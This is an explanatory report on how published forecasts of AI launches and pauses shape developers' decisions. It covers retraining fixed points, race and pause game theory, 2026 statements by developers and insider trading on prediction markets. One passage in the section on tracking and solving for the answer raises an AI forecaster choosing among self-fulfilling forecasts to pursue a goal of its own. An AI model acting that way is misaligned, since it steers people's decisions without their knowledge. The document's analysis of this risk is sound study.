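If the forecast is a single date and the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of the slope. The theorem then gives the same condition as before, that the slope must be between −1 and 1.

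Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any of the theorem's conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, restates the theorem and that there is no guarantee without its conditions. A forecaster can still succeed without them, as the one who moved 40% of the way did with a slope of −1.5.

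Perdomo and colleagues also prove that smaller steps lead to a stable point, but only for weak reactions. Their condition limits the size of the reaction and ignores its direction, so it can't distinguish a slope of −1.5, where smaller steps reach a stable point, from a slope of 1.5, where they don't.

Including older data can have a similar effect to taking smaller steps. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining with data from earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining with only the latest data.

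Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, is a related idea from game theory. Each player looks at how often its rival has made each choice and chooses its best response to those frequencies. Because the release-date formula uses squared costs, a developer only needs to know its rival's average past date to choose its best response.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the average of the first forecast, week 20, and all the release dates planned since. With the slope of −1.5, the forecasts run 20, 17.5, 17.9, 17.97, so averaging prevents the growing swings. But with the slope of 0.8, averaging takes about 45 revisions to move the forecast from week 20 to week 16, only halfway to the correct forecast. Publishing the latest planned date each time would move it about as far in three revisions.

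Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Narang and colleagues studied competing decision-makers whose choices all affect the same population. Under suitable conditions, these decision-makers reach a stable point if they all keep retraining their models. Platforms that publish forecasts of the same launch are in a similar position, since developers may react to all of the forecasts.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that if every player chooses its best response to calibrated forecasts of the other players' choices, the long-run frequencies of their combined choices approach a correlated equilibrium. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as predicted, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal recommending a choice, and no player would gain by ignoring it.

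The two developers that want to launch three weeks apart could follow such a signal. Before each generation of models, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide which developer to forecast for week 18.5 and which for week 21.5. Each developer would do best to follow the forecast, and over time each would go first about half the time. But Foster and Vohra's result concerns long-run frequencies and doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. In the earlier choice between March and May, always launching in March would also satisfy it.

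Perdomo (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts are possible even when the reaction function jumps, if the forecaster can choose forecasts at random. In the example with the officials, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 51%. The chance of release would be 80% after a forecast of 50% and 20% after a forecast of 51%. Overall, the developer would release its model half the time, which is close to both forecasts.

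These forecasts would be useless to a rival that took them at face value, because they are always about 50% when the true chance is either 80% or 20%. Perdomo proves more generally that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in the outcome. Readers who knew how the officials reacted could learn much more from whether the forecast was 50% or 51%.

All these results are hard to apply to AI developers because they depend on repeated forecasts. Perdomo's simplest guarantee is that the average forecast will be close to the average outcome. His formula requires about 6,300 rounds for a 95% chance that the two averages are within ten percentage points of each other. If five developers each made 8 major releases a year, with each release counting as one round, this would take more than 150 years. The formula gives a cautious upper limit on the number of rounds needed, so far fewer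 might be enough, but a forecaster can't count on that.

Each launch gives a forecaster only one outcome to learn from. Perdomo and colleagues face a similar difficulty when a model learns from a limited sample. Their guarantee for full retraining then holds only if the reaction stays below half the previous limit, and it ensures only that the model will get close to the stable point.

The 2020 theorem also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, no matter when people use it. AI developers change too quickly for that assumption to hold. A developer that raises money, loses customers or catches up with a rival may give competition a different weight, which moves the correct forecast. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the correct forecast moves half a week earlier between revisions. A tracking forecast would eventually miss each planned date by half a week and stay two and a half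 weeks from the correct forecast.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how developers react to forecasts. A bank can see which of its borrowers default, but a forecaster usually learns of a developer's new plan only through leaks, if at all, and may then mistake an old plan for a reaction to the latest forecast. Developers who realise they are being watched may also try to influence what forecasters see.

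### Tracking compared with solving for the answer

A forecaster who knows the reaction function doesn't need to track anything. With k = 4, they can solve F = 2.4 + 0.8F and publish week 12 immediately.

Grunberg and Modigliani had this kind of forecaster in mind. The philosopher Roger Buck had described their theorem as a series of wrong forecasts, each allowing for the reaction to the last, until one is correct. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) called this a tempting mistake. The distinction matters in the example with slope −1.5, where a forecast of week 18 is correct but a forecaster who revised the forecast after every change of plan would never reach it.

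However, solving for the answer can do more damage than tracking if the forecaster misjudges the reaction. Suppose the forecaster thinks k is 4, but it is 1. The forecaster publishes week 12, and both developers launch in week 15, three weeks earlier than if each had correctly predicted the other. A tracking forecaster who started at week 20 would have been wrong by only one week and left the developers more time. If the forecaster instead thinks k is 1, but it is 4, the published date is week 18 and the developers plan for week 16.8. The forecast differs from the plan by only 1.2 weeks, less than the tracking forecaster's first error of 1.6 weeks, but it is six weeks later than the correct forecast of week 12.

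A forecaster could try to estimate the slope from the developers' earlier reactions. With k = 4, changing the forecast from week 20 to week 18.4 moves the plans from week 18.4 to week 17.12. Dividing the 1.28-week change in the plans by the 1.6-week change in the forecast gives a slope of 0.8, from which the forecaster can calculate that the correct forecast is week 12. But if the second plan is reported one working day (0.2 weeks) too late, the calculation gives week 15.1, and if it is reported one day too early, the calculation gives a date before week 0. Leaks are rarely accurate enough for this method, so the forecaster would need many observations or a good understanding of the developers' motives.

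Prediction markets may combine the two approaches. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market price ends up close to a fixed point if each trader is a small part of the market. A small trader can't profit by changing the outcome, so they bet against any price that looks wrong. In the example with the uncertain threshold, a trader who understood the officials would sell at a price of 52%, where the true chance was 44%, and buy at 48%, where it was 56%. These trades would move the price towards 50% without anyone having to publish a series of wrong forecasts.

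A small market like Polymarket's on the release of Astra may not work this way, because a single wealthy trader might be able to move the price. Traders also need to understand how developers and officials react. If they follow only leaks about the latest plans, the price becomes another tracking forecast.

When several forecasts would each be correct if published, a forecaster who solves for the answer has to choose one. In the earlier example, a trusted forecaster could publish either March or May and be right, although both developers would prefer May. A tracking forecaster doesn't choose deliberately, because its result depends on where its forecasts start. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage when the forecaster is an AI system, since a system that doesn't choose between correct forecasts can't use the choice to pursue a goal of its own. But the two developers could end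 up launching in March because the first rumour happened to give that month.

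## How forecasts of a rival's pause affect the decision to pause

Two developers deciding whether to pause can get stuck like the two choosing between March and May, because each may want to pause only if the other does. Suppose developer A values the possible outcomes as follows, where a higher number is better, and developer B's values mirror A's:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8 | 2 |
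| **A races** | 7 | 4 |

Racing here means training and releasing models at full speed. Developers A and B each do best if both pause, perhaps because this gives them time to fix dangerous faults. A does worst if it pauses alone, because B takes A's customers while the danger remains.

If p is the chance that B pauses, pausing is worth 8p + 2(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Pausing is better only if p is more than 2/3.

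Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes a 50% chance that each developer will pause. This is too low for either to risk pausing, so both race. If the forecaster publishes 80% instead, both pause. As in the earlier example of firms deciding whether to launch without testing, either forecast can lead to an outcome that seems to confirm it, even though the true chance of a pause is 0% after the first forecast and 100% after the second.

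A forecast that A only partly trusts may change nothing. If A's staff think B has a 40% chance of pausing and give the forecast of 80% a weight of one quarter, their estimate rises to 50% and A still races. A would pause only if they gave the forecast a weight of more than two thirds.

A paused rival is easy to overtake, so racing while the rival pauses may be worth 9 rather than 7. In that case, racing is better for A whatever B does, and no forecast of B's behaviour can make A pause. Both developers would still prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would break the pause if it could. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and getting out of it requires a penalty for racing.

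### How far competing firms go before they stop

Whether the 7 or the 9 is more realistic may depend on how dangerous the technology has become. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, after which they can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster may permanently destroy the profits of both, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

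If its rival has stopped, a firm gains from continuing as long as its profit's growth rate exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive. In one example, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 80% per unit of time when the firms are level, while the hazard rises from 20% at the start to 80% by time 3.5. A firm whose rival had never left the starting point would stop at about time 1.9, because it would already have most of the market and so less to gain.

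Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading technology always ends up between these two points if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Competition can push it well past the point where a firm without a serious rival would stop, but not past 3.5. At 3.5, either firm can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop too, because continuing alone is no longer worth the risk.

Before time 3.5, a firm would keep going even if a rival at the same level stopped, as in the table with the 9. After that, it would stop if its rival did, as in the table with the 7. A forecast of a rival's pause should therefore affect a firm's decision more late in a race than early.

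### Slow news and rivals that might never stop

In practice, a firm may take months to learn that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a random detection lag and illustrate it with a very dangerous technology. If the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25%, and the firm discounts future profits at 10%. Racing leads to a disaster after one year on average. (The paper's stated conditions would require a discount rate above 25% here, but the high risk of disaster keeps all the values finite.)

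As multiples of its current yearly profit, the main outcomes are worth the following to a firm:

- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race until there is a disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does

Suppose each firm is certain that its rival would stop if it learned that the firm had stopped. Stopping first is then better than racing forever if the average detection lag is less than 15 years. The limit is this long because a joint stop is so much better than racing forever that even a small chance of one justifies stopping first. With a 15-year lag, the chance that the rival learns of the stop before a disaster is only 1 in 16.

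If news of a rival's pause travels more slowly than a certain threshold, racing forever is an equilibrium even though both firms are rational. If it travels faster, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second, so they tend to go too far. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay in the news.

Trust makes a bigger difference. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh find up to three zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With the same numbers as before, their formulas give these boundaries:

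| Average detection lag | All equilibria are races | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 1 year | Below 11% | Never | Above 11% |
| 6 months | Below 7.9% | Never | Above 7.9% |
| 1 month | Below 5.2% | Never | Above 5.2% |

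Even in the last column, two rational firms may race forever, but this becomes rare as trust grows. With a one-month lag and 20% trust, it happens at most 5% of the time.

Getting news about a rival sooner doesn't always help firms stop racing. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the news arrives four years late, the firms can stop together. If it arrives one or two years late, they can only race. If it arrives six months late, racing forever is again ruled out.

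Suppose both firms plan to stop today. A can stop as planned or carry on until it has confirmation that B has stopped. If B never stops, carrying on is worth 1.18 to A and stopping is worth 0.74. If B does stop, stopping at once is worth 10, while waiting for confirmation is worth 4.1 with a four-year lag and 5.5 with a two-year lag, because a disaster may come before the confirmation. Given an 8% chance that B stops, stopping at once is worth 1.48 on average. Waiting is worth 1.41 with the four-year lag and 1.52 with the two-year lag, so faster confirmation gives A a reason to abandon the plan.

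With a six-month lag, A no longer needs a joint plan. If A stops first, a rational B will probably find out and stop before there is a disaster, so stopping first is worth slightly more to A than racing forever.

These percentages are low only because the example makes a joint stop much more valuable than a race. With a less dangerous technology, firms would need more trust. The result also depends on stops being permanent, which puts a firm that stops before its rival at a disadvantage. Fudenberg and Koh left restarts for future work and took up a version of the problem a month later.

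### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can choose any speed from zero to a maximum at any moment, so a firm that slows down can speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. There is risk whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, and none otherwise. Firms are pacing if they advance together at the speed of safety research, and racing if they advance at full speed.

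Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress at full speed lowers it. Each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β when both race, and at g(α − β) when both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, but also brings the hazard. Firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard is lower than this extra growth.

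A higher hazard doesn't rule out racing straight away. If B will race whatever happens, a leading firm A that slows to the speed of safety research gives up growth of (1 − g)α. It does better to keep racing unless the hazard is higher than that. The hazard therefore falls into one of three ranges:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race and can't sustain pacing
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria
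- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not

If the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally harmful.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and g is one half. If the unit of time is ten years, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 10% a year, and the boundaries are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. With a hazard of 9% a year, pacing is worth 4.0 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing is worth only 3.4 times. Both firms would prefer to pace, but they race if each expects the other to.

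Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from one half to three quarters, the boundaries fall to 2.5% and 5%, so a hazard of 4% moves from the range where firms can only race to the range where they can either race or pace. The AI also improves faster under pacing, so firms give up less by choosing it.

The model so far assumes that each firm can see how advanced the other's AI is. But developers have internal AI models that rivals can't examine. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing an AI model and releasing it, and assume that rivals learn about it only when it is released. A firm can then race in secret. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the lag is a year, the cheating firm is half a year's work ahead by the time its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

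For the same example with a constant hazard, their formula gives the longest lag at which firms can still sustain pacing:

| Hazard per year when AI is ahead of safety research | Equilibria if rivals can see internal models | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | Pacing is impossible |
| 5.5% | Racing or pacing | 5 months |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 11 months |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | 3.5 years |
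| 12% | Pacing | Any |

OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra about a month before it began rolling it out, and its staff may have had the model for longer. In this example, a lag of a few months would matter only if the hazard were just above 5%. Nobody knows the right numbers, though, and with different ones the lag could matter much more.

In this version of the model, only released AI can cause a disaster, so racing in secret is safe until release. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a firm that cheats faces the risk before it earns anything from its lead, so firms should be less tempted to cheat.

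Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organisation METR, work inside the company and track its internal models. In their model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news can make a joint stop impossible. The results differ because a pacing firm can speed up again if it discovers that its rival has cheated, while a firm that has stopped for good can't and so has more reason to wait for proof.

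### Where a forecast would enter these models

Neither paper includes a forecaster, so the effect of a forecast has to be inferred. The most obvious effect is to raise or lower trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, with a two-year lag, a forecast that raised each firm's trust from 8% to 12% would make it possible for the firms to stop together. They would still need to expect each other to stop on the same date, and a widely read forecast could also supply that date.

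A forecast that B will pause is different from a forecast that B would pause if A did. When trust is at 8% and the lag is two years, even two rational firms will race, so a forecaster could correctly publish a 0% chance that B will stop. A might take this as proof that B would never stop, and trust it even less, although B might still stop if A did. A conditional forecast would be more useful to A, though it is hard to check unless A stops.

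Forecasters could also shorten the detection lag. If B quietly halts a training run and the prediction-market price for its next release falls sharply, A may learn of the halt months earlier than it otherwise would. But in both models the news is always true, whereas a market price can also fall because of a false rumour. With trust at 8%, even accurate news could do harm by cutting the lag from four years to two.

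False alarms could be worse when firms are pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing in the middle range of hazards because both threaten to race forever once either appears to have sped up. If a firm treated a leak about its rival's secret model as proof that the rival had sped up, a single false leak would end the pacing permanently. With a more forgiving threat, pacing would survive some false leaks, but firms would be less deterred from cheating.

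In the middle range, a trusted forecast could determine whether firms race or pace, as it determines whether both developers pause in the table with the 7. Outside that range, a forecast could at most change the timing.

### Pausing from behind

Some people argue that a developer that is behind should pause first, without waiting for an agreement. Suppose the first developer to reach a certain level of AI will gain lasting control, and the laggard can't get there first. The leader could make a disaster less likely by taking more time, but it fears being overtaken. If the laggard visibly pauses, the leader can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, and the laggard gives up little because it would have lost the race anyway.

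For example, suppose the risk of disaster is 30% if the leader hurries and 20% if it slows down. The laggard values its own safe victory at 1, the leader's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If the laggard races, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If it pauses, its expected payoff rises with the chance that the leader slows down in response, from 0.35 when there is no chance to 0.375 when the chance is 50%.

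The argument depends heavily on the laggard having no chance of winning. If it has a chance, and the risk of disaster is 30% whoever wins, pausing is better only when that chance is below about 7%. If the leader is only 20% likely to respond, the limit falls to about 3%. A laggard a few months behind could easily think its chances are better than that.

The laggard must also have little to gain from coming second. In the example, pausing raises its payoff by only 0.025, so pausing would be a mistake if the lost sales were worth more than 2.5% of a victory. Today's AI developers can earn a lot without being first, so the argument fits a race for lasting control much better than an ordinary product launch.

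The bargain also requires the leader to know that the laggard has paused and to find out quickly if the laggard resumes. If the leader is six months ahead and takes two months to notice that the laggard has resumed, its lead shrinks to four months. The leader also has to consider every other developer, because a pause by the company in third place gives the leader no extra time if the company in second place keeps racing.

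*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the laggard races to catch up, while the leader may slow down and wait. If the laggard also slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and so would be less willing to wait at all. The model has no finish line, and the laggard earns more with every improvement to its AI. Pausing makes sense for a laggard if the leader would then feel safe enough to slow down, but it backfires if the leader is waiting for the laggard to catch up.

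A forecast that the laggard will pause could make the leader either more or less likely to pause. The forecast would be most dangerous if it were wrong and the leader believed it, since the leader might slow down while the laggard secretly caught up.

### What developers said about pausing in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied, "I would prefer that." In another panel, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." Transformer reported both conversations in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. *Racing to Ruin* combines them, which makes it look as if Amodei endorsed a pause, when he agreed only to a slightly slower pace.

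Transformer called the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma, which would match the table with the 9. But Hassabis's answer fits either table, because in each one both developers prefer a joint pause to a race. It would have been more revealing to ask whether he would keep to the pause if Google could secretly break it. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Developers need enforcement if they would break an agreement whenever they could, but they might also ask for it if they merely distrusted each other.

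Anthropic changed its rules on pausing when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. The old policy set out the safeguards that Anthropic would need at each level of AI capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

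Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, gives the reasoning in more detail. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't yet arisen. Anthropic expects to end up with the 2 in the first table. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model allows a more hopeful result, in which a credible commitment to caution slows rivals down.

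Anthropic's new policy makes some of its behaviour depend on its rivals. It includes commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there were strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models had robust safeguards. If competitors are moving ahead with weaker protections, Anthropic "will not necessarily delay".

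A forecast of rivals' behaviour is therefore relevant to Anthropic's decision, but probably wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose "confident" means 90% sure. In the table with the 7, Anthropic would gain from pausing if it thought a rival was 70% likely to pause, but its policy wouldn't commit it to pausing. If the rival had the same rule, each would wait for proof that the other had acted, much like the firms in *Racing to Ruin* that wait for confirmation.

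The change may also have made other promises to pause less credible. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments by AI laboratories worthless. A forecaster who shares this view should assign a lower probability to a promised pause, and developers who share it will need stronger evidence before they pause in response.

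In July, more than 1,300 people, including staff from several competing companies, signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, but didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, Fortune (2026) reported. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause". The letter is evidence that staff at rival companies want the option to slow down, but it gives a forecaster little reason to expect a pause soon.

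### Whether rivals followed each other

The pauses of August and September 2026 followed incidents with developers' own models, so they are weak evidence of how developers react to rivals. An incident can change the numbers in the table. If A discovers that its models are more dangerous than it thought, the value to A of racing while B also races might fall from 4 to 1. If the other numbers stay the same, pausing is then better for A whatever B does, so a forecast of B's behaviour is irrelevant to A's decision, as it was in the example with the 9.

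Such a pause could still influence B by revealing a danger. If B's models are similar enough to fail in the same way, B should also value racing less. A forecast that A will pause because of a fault might then persuade B to run more tests, but B would have no such reason if the forecast cited a shortage of computer chips.

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, while its rivals continued to release products. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* dates Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the same day. Anthropic then released Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, on 7 October, and Google announced an AI agent for the workplace on 8 October. By early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place among AI models.

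Anthropic and Google kept launching products, but so did OpenAI, which released GPT-6.1 Sol. To match OpenAI's decision, they would only have had to hold back one especially powerful model, which a company can do without telling anyone. OpenAI's restraint may also have been brief, since it planned to put GPT-6.2 into ChatGPT in December.

The clearest case of one developer following another concerned outside evaluators. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", along with common safety standards and international coordination. Altman replied that the evaluators were a great idea and said "we will do the same". Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay, although critics called the informal agreement a cartel.

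Developers can pace their work without pausing, so they may have been pacing even though the launches of early October did not look like a pause, as International Business Times Australia remarks. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes pacing firms as continuing to improve their AI at the speed of safety research. A cheaper model or a new interface also needn't advance the frontier. To tell whether developers were pacing, an outsider would need to know how quickly their best internal models were improving.

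Evaluators with employee-like access could find out whether a developer has actually paused. Judging by the models, this would matter more than another public endorsement of a slower pace, which a developer can easily give whether or not it intends to slow down. But evaluators would shorten the detection lag only if rivals learned what they found. If they report only to the company they are inspecting, its competitors will still have to rely on leaks and forecasts.

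## Insiders, markets and announcements that shape the forecast

Employees of an AI developer can reveal its plans by betting on them. Suppose a Polymarket contract on a launch this month trades at 30 cents, and an employee knows the launch is on Thursday. The contract will pay a dollar, so the employee profits by buying at any lower price. These purchases use up the cheapest offers and push the price up. A rival that sees it reach 60 cents may conclude a launch is close, even without knowing who bought.

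A rival can also look at the bets. Polymarket's public blockchain records show each bet, its winnings and the source of the money, but not the trader's name. Frances, in *Prediction Market Odds*, describes a September 2026 study of more than 400,000 settled Polymarket bets. The study found that bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced below 35% won 14% of the time across the platform, but 52% of the time in markets on military events, where some traders may have known secret plans. Other large accounts and automated trading services seemed to copy the successful traders, which would move the price further.

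The study gives no separate figure for AI launches. If markets on AI launches resemble the average market, a large bet on an unlikely launch date will usually lose, and a rival that responded to every such bet would mostly be responding to wrong guesses.

### Suspicious bets on AI launches

In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. However, The Verge had published a planned launch date of 9 December, so the traders may simply have acted on that report. Their winnings were also small compared with the nearly $10 million that The Information said people bet on OpenAI's latest model that week.

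The bets before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser in 2025 look more suspicious. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 new accounts appeared and bet a total of $309,486 on the date, an average of almost $24,000 each. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarises a Wired report that cites these figures from the financial data company Unusual Whales. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely to reflect inside knowledge, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

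OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used its confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". This is good evidence that at least one insider was involved in such betting, but it doesn't show who owned the 60 accounts.

Any search for suspicious trades will also pick up lucky ones. The data site Struct counted 3,568 traders in a Polymarket market on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0. If that many people each made five bets at even odds, about 112 of them would win all five by chance. Luck does not easily explain 13 new accounts making large bets on the same launch, unless other new accounts were betting just as much on the wrong dates. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that an AI search tool found accounts "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", and luck is a more plausible explanation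 for some of those.

An account called AlphaRaccoon won over $150,000 by betting on the day Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to Gizmodo. It then made more than $1 million betting on Google's list of the most popular searches of 2025. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, alleging that he ran the account and used confidential search data. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million. The charges are not over the Gemini bet, which the press release doesn't mention.

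The case also suggests that an insider's bets may fail to correct a price. According to the complaint, as Fortune (2026) relays it, Spagnuolo bet that the singer d4vd would be the most searched person when Polymarket's price implied a chance near zero. D4vd came top, and The Defiant called it a rare case in which Polymarket and many of its best-informed users were "utterly wrong". Other traders were confident enough to keep betting against d4vd, and an insider has a reason to buy slowly to keep the contracts cheap. A low price for a launch this month is therefore weak evidence that no employee expects one.

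When the price does move, it may move too late to help rivals. A rival that noticed the bets on OpenAI's browser had less than two days to respond. That is enough time to change the hour of a launch, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, but not to finish a model or cut short several weeks of safety testing. An insider who bets a month ahead would give rivals more useful information, but would take a greater risk that the developer changes its plans.

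### Rules against insider trading

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to welcome informed traders. Gizmodo recounts that he told Axios the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". But Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that on 23 March 2026 Polymarket banned the use of stolen confidential information and illegal tips, as well as bets by people who can influence the outcome.

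The rule covers trades that break a duty of "trust or confidence", even if the trader got the information second-hand, according to the law firm Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). An OpenAI engineer therefore can't legally bet on a confidential launch date, and a friend who hears it from the engineer probably can't either. A stranger who finds a model's name in public source code probably can, because they have no duty to keep it secret.

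Kalshi already barred insiders from trading, and its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) applied this rule to an editor for the YouTuber MrBeast. Kalshi fined and suspended him after its staff noticed "near-perfect trading success on markets with low odds", according to CBS News' *Kalshi fines and suspends MrBeast employee for insider trading*. In October, Kalshi was examining a few small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports.

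The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, also claims the power to prosecute insider trading in these markets (Littman, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026). The Google case will test that claim. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) cites an earlier ruling that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has commercial value of its own. The government may also struggle to show that bets on Google's search list are swaps, a type of financial contract the CFTC regulates, because the result mainly affects Google's own revenue.

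Information about an AI launch might pass the first test more easily, since a rival could profit from knowing the date. A major launch can also affect other companies' revenue, which would help the information pass the second test. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* lists product-release dates among the information that employees could exploit. However, no court seems to have ruled on a bet about an AI release.

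Stricter enforcement could make prices less informative, because it discourages the people who know most, or more informative, because it may keep other traders in the market. Dubach compares prediction markets with the economist George Akerlof's model of used-car sales, in which buyers withdraw because sellers know more about the cars. If ordinary traders expect to lose to insiders, they may leave, and insiders will then have few people to bet against. Enforcement is harder on Polymarket's main international site, which Frances says generally doesn't check users' identities.

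### The cost of moving a price

People can also move a price without knowing anything about a launch. A developer might do this to mislead a rival about the date, and a trader might do it to profit from people who copy large bets.

Robin Hanson, an economist, designed an automated market maker that makes the cost easy to calculate. It is a program that always offers to trade, and raises the price of "yes" as people buy it. If a trader pushes the price from p to q by buying "yes", their profit is

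b × ln(q/p) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is the liquidity parameter. A higher b means that it takes more money to move the price.

Suppose b is $10,000, the true chance of a launch is 30%, and a trader pushes the price from 30% to 60%. The trader buys about 12,500 contracts for $5,596. If there is no launch, the trader loses all of this, and if there is one, the profit is $6,931. The expected loss is 0.7 × $5,596 − 0.3 × $6,931, or $1,838. Smaller pushes are much cheaper:

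| New price, starting from a true 30% | Money at risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $741 | $56 |
| 45% | $2,412 | $472 |
| 60% | $5,596 | $1,838 |
| 90% | $19,459 | $10,326 |

A small change in the market price can still change a firm's decision. In the earlier example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a firm should launch without testing if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to do so. If the true chance were 50% and the firm fully trusted the market, someone could get it to launch without testing by pushing the price to 60%, at an expected cost of only $204.

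A developer that bets against its own plans loses more, because it already knows the outcome. If it has no launch planned and pushes the price from 30% to 60%, it can expect to lose the whole $5,596. If it is about to launch and pushes the price from 60% down to 30% to hide this, it loses $6,931. Both amounts are trivial for a large company. The risk of discovery is probably a stronger deterrent, since Polymarket's rules now forbid bets by anyone who can influence the outcome. The rules also ban several kinds of market manipulation, including fictitious transactions (Finance Magnates, *Polymarket Curbs Insider Bets*).

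Polymarket uses an order book, a list of traders' current offers to buy and sell, so the cost of moving its prices depends on how many offers there are. In July 2026, Orrery recorded a 60-cent gap between the best offers to buy and to sell in a market on a Gemini release. One small order inside a gap that wide can change the displayed probability a lot. Another market, described in Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released*, had only about $4,100 of liquidity and $192 of trading in a day. The Gemini 3.0 market that Struct tracked had $6 million of trading, so a lasting change in its price would probably have cost far more.

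### Whether other traders correct the price

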